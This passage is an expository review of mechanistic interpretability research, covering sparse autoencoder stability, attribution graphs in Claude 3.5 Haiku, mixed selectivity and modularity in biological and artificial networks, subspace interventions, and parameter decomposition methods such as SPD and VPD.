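The list f contains the autoencoder's own units, called latents, and is usually much longer than x. The function σ prevents negative values and keeps most latents at zero. Each latent has a direction, given by one column of W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder thus learns to rebuild the activity from a few directions at a time. Researchers then label each latent according to the texts that activate it.

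Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders that start from different random weights often learn different latents. If the latents are the model's own features, the autoencoders should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted two latents as shared if their directions in both W_enc and W_dec had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42 percent of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

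The overlap fell as the autoencoders grew, which counts against the idea that a large enough autoencoder will find the true list of features. Longer training increased the overlap, and some older designs were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. Many of the unshared latents still had clear explanations, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a unit the model uses.

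Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller autoencoders and compared only the directions in W_dec.

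Removing a set of stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

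Yet together the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Autoencoders can divide such a region in different ways. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn three perpendicular directions and another might learn the direction equally close to all three. That direction has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as a different latent even though it lies in the same space. A claim about the region may therefore hold across runs even if a claim about one latent in it doesn't.

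Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and these reconstructed the activity almost as well as ordinary ones. Consistency therefore need not reduce accuracy much. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can also work well without being consistent. And even a latent that appears in every run may be a product of the training method, since all the runs use the same penalty.

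### How the size of an autoencoder changes its units

Leask and colleagues give an example of how the penalty can mislead. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The penalty is lower for the nine combinations, even though the model uses only six features.

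The choice between six latents and nine affects what an ablation seems to show. With six, removing "blue" disrupts every blue shape, while with nine, removing "blue square" leaves the blue circle unaffected. Either result could support a simple claim about what a part does, but "blue square" would not be a unit in the model.

Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. For example, a latent for Einstein split into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. But smaller autoencoders can miss features entirely. When the researchers moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some of them improved the reconstruction, so part of the smaller one's error must have come from features it lacked.

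They conclude that there is no single right size and recommend trying several for each task. Hu and colleagues would go further and treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the information survives in the wider population without it, and those who find a pattern across the population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

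### Joining features into an explanation

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, another Anthropic study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) connect features into what they call attribution graphs. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

They first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs instead of its own input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

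The researchers then replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with the substitute. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of the test prompts. This figure may understate how well the substitute matches the original, because the test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. Small errors can also build up from layer to layer. For Haiku, the substitute's average reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

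To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the LayerNorm divisors at the values they had in the original run. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the researchers have corrected it, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The advantage of this arrangement is that the inputs to each feature simply add up:

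contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The graph shows these contributions from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the next token. It can contain millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers typically discard about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 percent. They then group similar features by hand.

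### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path computes the last digit. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate another feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum, for example as roughly 92. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so together the paths lead to 95.

This differs from carrying a 1, as children learn to do at school. If Llama 3.1 8B adds like the other model, that could be why the earlier search for a carry in Llama did poorly, though nobody has shown that the two models use the same method.

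Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing groups of features in Haiku, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 made Haiku answer 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph predicted which path would fail, but that wasn't enough to predict the new answer.

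Tests on many features gave similarly mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same disturbance in the model and in the corrected substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

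The size of the effects could differ greatly between the substitute and the model. The mismatch was worse for larger transcoders, even though they reproduce the model's normal activity more accurately, so accuracy on undisturbed runs doesn't ensure that the substitute responds to disturbances as the model does. Similarly, in the networks with known circuits, the most faithful circuits didn't always contain the true connections.

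The interventions are also more artificial than an ablation, because they reverse features instead of only removing them. The researchers held attention patterns fixed in these tests too. So the results are better evidence about which features influence which others than about how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

### What the substitute leaves out

The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so their contribution remains unexplained. The graph also shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it from one word rather than another. This matters when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the attention heads attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since described a way to explain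 attention patterns through features and add these explanations to the graphs, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The substitute can also hide steps in the MLP blocks. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If this happens in the real model, the shorter graph leaves it out.

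Each graph describes only one prompt. The connection weights between features stay the same across prompts, but superposition makes them hard to interpret. In the toy network, the connection between f1 and f2 has a weight of −0.5, but it has no effect on the output if the two never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections in the 18-layer model. The strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games were often to unrelated concepts.

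The connections made more sense after the researchers weighted them by how often the features were active together. But this weighting gives some extremely weak connections a high rank, and it makes the importance of a connection depend on the texts used to measure it.

Some evidence suggests that graphs for different prompts share parts. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison describes a companion study in which Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. When Anthropic made the method available for other models, it said only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

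## Networks trained on many tasks: modules that are not neurons

Some researchers use autoencoders to divide a model's activity into thousands of narrow features. Others look for a few larger parts, each of which supports a whole task. Such a part may be a subspace that extends over every neuron, so a network could have separate parts for separate tasks even if no single neuron is specialised.

### Why a brain might mix its signals

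Mixed selectivity is common in prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps with memory and planning. In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then had to recognise the sequence when they saw it again, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. One neuron responded most when a particular object came first, but more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task.

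This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the neuron's response to the object depends on the task. With linear mixed selectivity, the neuron's response would be the sum of a fixed response to the task and a fixed response to the object.

Nonlinear mixing can make information easier to use. Suppose a later neuron should fire for object A in the recognition task and for object B in the recall task, but not otherwise.

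| Situation | Object neuron | Task neuron | Mixed neuron | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, recall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The later neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. This can't work with only the object neuron and the task neuron as inputs. Each is active in one situation where the later neuron should fire and one where it shouldn't, so whatever the weights, the totals for the two situations where it should fire add up to the same amount as the totals for the two where it shouldn't. With the mixed neuron as a third input, the sum 1 − object − task + 2 × mixed gives the right output every time.

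The researchers analysed 237 prefrontal neurons across all 24 combinations of first object, second object and task. They estimated that a large enough population of such neurons would have 24 independent dimensions of activity, the most that 24 combinations allow. A population of specialised neurons would have had fewer than 8. The number of dimensions fell on recall trials in which the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions. However, nobody tested this by removing the mixing.

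The researchers also added noise to the recorded data until each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks. A program could still tell the tasks apart from the activity of the whole population, and it did better with more neurons. A list of each neuron's average responses would therefore have missed some of the information that distinguishes the tasks.

It is still uncertain how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in both prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in prefrontal.

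### Clusters of units that share a computation

Training an animal on even a few tasks takes a long time, so researchers use artificial recurrent networks to study how one network handles many. The units of a recurrent network send signals back to one another, so its activity changes over time even when its input doesn't. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe such a network by

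τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + noise)

Here h is the list of all the units' activities, u is the input, and τ sets how quickly the activity changes. W_rec contains the connections between the units, W_in contains the connections from the input, and b contains a constant for each unit. The activation function σ determines how a unit responds to its total input. Softplus keeps a unit's activity positive, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.

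Researchers had earlier trained single networks on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, with one part of the input specifying which task to perform. In a softplus network, the units formed about a dozen clusters, each active in a different set of tasks. One cluster specialised in tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus. Silencing a cluster impaired mainly the tasks that used its computation.

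But whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function. Over 80 percent of the networks with softplus or the similar ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80 percent of those with tanh or a version of tanh without negative values had only two, the fewest the method could return. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* reports that the activation function also had an unexpectedly strong influence in simpler networks.

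Driscoll and colleagues think that a network must use perpendicular directions for computations that could interfere with each other, and that positive activity makes these directions line up with units. Arithmetic supports the second claim. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. If no activity is negative, no product is negative, so the sum is zero only if no unit is active in both patterns. If activity can be negative, perpendicular patterns can share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

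This may not be the whole explanation, because the earlier networks without clear clusters included some whose activity was never negative.

### Attractors that several tasks reuse

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know what the clusters do, so they looked for the network's fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that would stay the same as long as the input stayed the same. Without noise, it satisfies

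h = σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

A fixed point is an attractor if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If the network moves away, the fixed point is unstable.

In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a stimulus in some direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction. While it waits, its activity settles on a ring attractor, an approximate ring of fixed points. The activity can rest anywhere on the ring, and its position stores the direction. At first the ring is perpendicular to the network's output weights, so the memory does not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring turns towards those weights and the network responds.

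MemoryAnti is the same except that the network must respond in the opposite direction. A network that had learned both tasks used the same ring for both. Earlier, while the stimulus was present, the task signal sent the activity towards different fixed points in the two tasks.

To test whether two tasks share a fixed point, the researchers gradually changed the input from one task's signal to the other's and followed the fixed point. If it moved smoothly and kept its character, they counted it as shared. They call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif. Networks trained on 15 tasks also reused motifs for remembering categories and for making decisions. Even large networks without noise shared motifs, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain the sharing.

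The test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't, because a fixed point that jumps when the input changes along one path might still move smoothly along another. The method also suits these tasks particularly well. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which uses the same 15 tasks, notes that their inputs stay constant within each phase and change abruptly between phases. Driscoll and colleagues concede that fixed points may explain less when inputs change continuously.

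### What lesions did to the motifs

Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters in a softplus network with 128 units. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, it hardly moved the fixed points while the stimulus was present, but during the response the ring no longer turned far enough towards the output weights. Silencing another cluster disrupted MemoryAnti and left the fixed points in MemoryPro almost unchanged.

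These lesions are more informative than most because the researchers also examined what happened to the rest of the network, so they could see which step failed instead of inferring it from the errors. The labels are also better because they describe a step in the computation. Calling the first cluster "the MemoryPro cluster" would name it after a single task, like calling part of a chip the Donkey Kong transistor. The label "turns the remembered direction into a response" applies to any task that requires this step.

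However, the clusters don't match the motifs exactly. The cut-off between clusters was arbitrary, and the researchers combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions.

The motifs also helped to predict how quickly an intact network would learn a new task, which the lesions hadn't tested. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on other tasks, then fixed all the existing connections and trained only the signal for MemoryAnti. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one with the "opposite direction" motif and one with the memory motif, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all the other tasks. Networks without the "opposite direction" motif learned it much more slowly or failed.

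Tanh networks had similar relationships between tasks, but the clusters didn't line up with individual units. If these networks also have separate parts for separate computations, silencing units won't reveal them.

### Three ways to divide a network's activity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this possibility by removing subspaces. They multiply the network's activity h by a table of numbers Q and divide the result into three blocks:

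Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block is for task A, the second for task B, and the third for everything else. The experiments used three kinds of Q, each more flexible than the one before.

| Type of Q | What it can do | Example it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the units | Task A changes only unit 1, and task B only unit 2 |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | Task A changes both units equally, and task B changes them by equal and opposite amounts |
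| Invertible | Also stretch and skew the axes, within a limit | Task A changes only unit 1, and task B changes both units equally |

In the last example, let a be the signal for task A and b the signal for task B. Unit 1 has activity a + b, and unit 2 has activity b. The two tasks' directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation can't make them perpendicular because it preserves angles. But an invertible Q can subtract unit 2's activity from unit 1's, which recovers a.

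The researchers train Q together with a simple readout for each block, so that z_A contains enough information to produce the right answers for task A, and z_B for task B. They then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into unit activity and let the network continue. They summarise the damage with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

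Here s₁ and s₂ are the accuracy each task loses when its own block is removed, and c₁ and c₂ are the accuracy each loses when the other task's block is removed. An index near 1 means removing either block ruins one task and spares the other.

One set of tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. They averaged 87.2 percent accuracy on each, where guessing would give 50 percent. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8 percent for motion and 83.6 percent for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8 percent for colour and 84.6 percent for motion. The index is the smaller intended loss (0.314) minus the larger side effect (0.036), which gives 0.278. This result required an invertible Q. Removing units or rotated directions gave an index near zero, however many were removed.

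In the same networks, a direction that carries information may not matter to the behaviour. For each variable, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted it. The direction for motion explained 77 percent of the variation in motion, but erasing it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### When units look unspecialised

The main test used networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues compared one called Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with one called DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. To measure how specialised each unit was, they used an index that compares how much its activity varies in the two tasks:

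(variation in A − variation in B) / (variation in A + variation in B)

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, and one that varies only in task B scores −1. In the softplus network, 74 percent of units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30 percent in the tanh network. The researchers then removed either the most specialised units or the subspaces they had found.

| Removed parts | DDI in softplus network | DDI in tanh network |
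|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, searching for a better way to assign whole units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. The units looked unspecialised in every test, although removing subspaces impaired the two tasks separately.

The figures for the general linear map are somewhat inflated because they are the highest among all the block sizes and limits on Q that the researchers tested. During training, the researchers also kept the version of Q that did best on an approximate measure of the dissociation, so they selected partly for the result they were looking for. In the softplus network, the search missed the best linear map, since the map it found did slightly worse than the best rotation, which is itself a linear map.

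### Could the method create the parts it finds?

A flexible enough Q might impose a division that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the trained Q gave an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random tables that stretched the activity just as much and 0.010 for tables trained on shuffled answers. Flexibility alone was not enough to produce the higher index in those networks.

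The researchers didn't report these two controls for the networks behind the 0.37 and 0.47, but they did check pairs of tasks with overlapping computations in those networks, such as DM1 and a delayed version of it. Even with the best settings, the index for such pairs was at most 0.002 in the tanh network and 0.052 in the softplus network. This is good evidence that the method doesn't separate every pair of tasks it is given. It is less direct than a shuffled control because it doesn't show what an arbitrary division of Anti and DM1 would achieve.

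The subspaces are also not self-contained modules. In the motion and colour networks, removing the third block lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both tasks, so both tasks need something outside their own subspaces. A readout can get the right answers from one block, but that block's activity comes from running the whole network, as the neuron's did in the "Nobel Peace" example.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

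Saha and colleagues also applied the method to models of images and language. To separate content from style in images, they redrew 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. They trained one block to give similar activity for the same scene in different styles, and the other to give similar activity for different scenes in the same style.

They tested the blocks on new images by finding, for each image, the 99 others with the most similar activity in a block and counting how many had the same content or style. In the image model Swin-Base, sorting the units into two groups barely separated content from style. With an invertible Q, images of the same style were 16 times as common among the nearest neighbours in the style block as in the content block. Images with the same content were 5 times as common in the content block as in the style block. Most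 other image models showed a similar pattern, but the ResNet family did not.

The researchers also separated grammar from meaning in three language models, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, and subspaces again worked much better than groups of units. They acknowledge that sentences with the same meaning often share words, which makes the match in meaning easier to find.

The controls suggest that training can't separate every pair of properties. The separation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the content and style labels. They also failed to separate an image's exact content from its category, which was expected because the exact content determines the category.

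But retrieval shows only which images or sentences have similar activity, not what the model uses to produce an output. The network hardly needed the direction that predicted motion, and the content block may likewise matter less than retrieval suggests. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by removing the content block and checking whether the model becomes worse at recognising objects but can still judge textures.

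They also used the blocks to predict brain scans. The style block was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and the content block in higher ones. This fits what neuroscientists think those areas represent, but a correlation with brain activity doesn't show that either block has a separate function in the model.

### A direction that works without being used

An intervention that changes behaviour can still identify the wrong subspace. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that a subspace intervention may activate a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

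A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Neurons 1 and 3 copy the input x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is

2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

so it always equals x. Neuron 1 carries x but has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 could affect the output but never does. Now consider the direction that raises neurons 1 and 2 equally.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
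|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with the direction patched from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x = 1, with the direction erased | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Patching this direction changes the output from 1 to 5, as it would if the direction carried x to the output. Erasing the direction reduces the output to zero. An experimenter who ran both tests would conclude that the direction is sufficient and necessary, although x reaches the output only through neuron 3 in normal runs. Both interventions work by giving neuron 2 a value it never has in normal runs.

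One way to detect this is to examine the two halves of the direction separately. Neuron 1 has no effect on the output, so if the direction is genuine, leaving neuron 1 out of the patch should make no difference. But patching neuron 2 alone doesn't change the output, because neuron 2 is 0 in both runs.

Wu and colleagues disputed the broader argument in a reply. They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad it covers explanations Makelov and colleagues would accept, and that the illusions in real models result from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. This weakens the case that such illusions are common, but the three-neuron network still shows that they are possible, so a successful patch or removal isn't enough evidence by itself. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and they include a case where they think it identifies the right part.

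The problem applies to the double dissociations too, since erasing a direction can mislead in the same way as patching it. Saha and colleagues train their blocks to contain the answers, which is probably safer than training them to have the largest possible effect when altered. In the example, training a block to contain the answer gives no reason to include neuron 2, which contains no information.

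But an invertible Q can read a signal along one direction and remove it along another. If unit 1 has activity a + b and unit 2 has activity b, Q finds signal a by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, but removing that signal changes only unit 1. In a larger network, removing a signal this way could alter activity that the task doesn't normally use. Random and shuffled tables don't rule this out, because they test whether Q finds a real signal, not how the network responds when that signal is removed.

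### Separate wiring and separate functions

In all these experiments, researchers looked for specialised parts in a network's activity. Another approach is to build a network with separately wired parts and see whether their functions also become separate. Béna and Goodman (2025) did this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using small networks with two groups of units and varying the number of connections between them.

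Separate wiring generally did not guarantee separate functions, except when there were very few connections between the groups. This is plausible partly because even a few connections can carry important information. For example, a few signals are enough to indicate which of ten digits one group received as input, and the other group can then use that information. Simon's condition for studying parts separately concerns how strongly they interact, so it isn't enough to count the connections without measuring their effects.

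Specialisation emerged only when the inputs had features that could meaningfully vary separately. If two features always occur together, a group that responds to one will also appear to respond to the other. Specialisation was also more likely when the network had few resources.

Separate functions do not require separate wiring. Driscoll and colleagues found that specialised clusters developed in networks where any unit could connect to any other and nothing in the training explicitly rewarded modules. They suspect that the clusters developed because many of the tasks shared the same few steps.

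Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changed during a run, depending on when information passed between the groups and how much could pass at once. A group might at first respond only to its own input and later combine that input with information from the other group. Like a crab neuron that joins a second rhythm, it would then change roles although its connections stayed the same.

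## Splitting a language model's weights into removable parts

Features and subspaces are patterns in a network's activity. They show what the network represents at some point, but the weights turn one pattern into the next. Some researchers therefore divide the weights into parts instead.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for splitting up the weights themselves. A transcoder explains a model through a substitute that computes differently, so it is hard to tell which of the model's own weights implement a given feature. This makes it hard to predict what an edit to the weights will do, or how the model will behave on an unfamiliar kind of text.

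These methods all write the model's weights as a sum of simple components. On any one input, the model should need only a few of them, and removing the rest should not change the output.

### What a component is

The weights that connect one layer to the next form a matrix W, a table that turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs. The simplest component of such a table is a rank-one matrix. It measures the input along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U:

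output of the component = U × (V · x)

Suppose the matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). W is the sum of component A, which reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, 1), and component B, which reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 3).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |

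On the input (1, 1), removing all or part of B does not change the output. Both components contribute to all four numbers in W, so setting individual weights to zero would not separate them.

W is also the sum of its two columns, each of which is also a rank-one component. If the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), it needs one component for each input when W is split into A and B, but two when W is split into columns. If it only receives multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting W into columns works better. The methods look for the split that needs the fewest components for each input, so the parts they find depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

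### From a fixed number of components to random removals

Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes each APD component as a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network again with only the k most important components. Training adjusts the components so that this second run reproduces the original output and the components add up to the original weights. It also penalises complicated components.

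APD had three weaknesses. A hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory as the network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and APD found the right parts of small test networks only within a narrow range of settings. Slopes can also give badly wrong estimates of importance, as they do in attribution patching.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from an overlapping group of researchers, uses rank-one components of single matrices, which take much less memory. It also replaces the fixed k with a causal importance g for each component on each input. Small trained networks predict g, which runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). SPD then multiplies each component by a mask

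m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component always keeps its full strength. If g is 0, it may have any strength from zero to full. With g at 0.4 and r at 0.5, the strength is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Training mainly reduces

difference from the original output + β × sum of gᵖ

where β and p are settings that control the penalty on importance. If weakening a component changes the output, the first term pushes its g up. The second term pushes every g down. A further term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of all the toy networks its developers tried, including two that were too difficult for APD.

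### Why one removal is too easy a test

A decomposition can give the right output when all the unneeded components are removed at once, even if it is just a list of the inputs. For example, someone could split a network's single weight of 3 into a component of 3 for one input, another component of 3 for a second input, and a remainder of −3, since 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Keeping only the current input's component gives the right output. But if the other input's component stays at half strength while the remainder is removed, the weight becomes 4.5 and the output is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument with one invented component for every text in a training set.

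Removing everything at once can also hide parts that cancel. If component P adds 5 to a logit and component Q subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. SPD's random masks would reveal that the model depends on both.

Some masks weaken both of two interchangeable components, so they would also reveal a problem if the model needs at least one of them. But the penalty then favours marking only one as important, since the model works as long as that one stays. The other can get an importance of zero, and so count as removable, even if it contributes in every normal run.

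Random masks can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose a hundred components are supposedly unneeded, and half of them add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. If a mask sets their strengths at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the logit typically shifts by about 0.3. The worst mask keeps all the components that add and removes all those that subtract, which shifts the logit by 5.

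Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore trains against such choices as well as random ones. A second program repeatedly adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the decomposition to keep the output right. VPD also penalizes components that the model needs often, because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations.

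A decomposition can't reasonably be expected to resist this test completely, because in superposition, features that are absent from an input still cause slight interference, and a program free to choose any masks could add it all up. So when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they require the program to use the same r for a given component on every text in a batch. This favours masks that expose a systematic fault over masks that exploit the noise in one text.

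### How well the decomposed model works

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one components, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these per token, or about 2 percent.

The next table compares the model's average loss (its prediction error) under different masks. The last column gives the share of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

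| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means the model gives the right token about 20 percent less probability, on a geometric average. The last two rows also show that the supposedly unneeded components are together somewhat useful, since removing them entirely does more harm than weakening them at random.

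The worst-case results are much poorer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured them by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions and grows the more their predictions differ. The divergence was 0.83 after the opposing program had adjusted the masks 20 times, 3.8 after 80 adjustments, and 40 after 320. By comparison, they report that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly removable parts therefore can't be removed without greatly changing the model's predictions. The researchers think a better decomposition could withstand considerably more, but they don't know how much resistance an explanation needs.

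### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks with them at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained on the activity in each layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD under the conditions the transcoders were trained in.

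The transcoders did much worse under conditions that differed from their training. Some were trained on the original model's activity, and the best of these increased the loss by only 0.18 when they received that activity. When each received activity that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss increased by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors present also failed without them, which suggests that they had learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks. VPD increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested.

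VPD also seems less prone than transcoders to splitting one part into many narrow ones. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 10,000 above). The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

### Attention behaviour spread over several heads

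VPD divides whole attention matrices, so its components can extend over several heads, and most do. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query component and one key component that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other had little effect. A researcher who studied heads separately might still call one head in this layer the previous-token head, because it attends mainly to the previous token.

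Ablating the previous-token head would therefore remove only part of the mechanism. It would also remove whatever else that head does, because many other components pass through it.

### Six components or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for circuits behind particular predictions. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the components needed for this prediction, at first testing only what happens when all the others are removed.

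This search found six components. Four of them carry the female gender of "princess" forward to "lost", mostly through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Running only these six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the researchers left the other components in at the worst possible strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005.

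A search that included worst-case masks found 150 components, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six can do better than the full model because the rest of the model also promotes words that compete with "her". The six components are enough to produce the word, but they don't explain how the intact model chooses it. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits, which usually tests a circuit with everything else removed or replaced in one fixed way.

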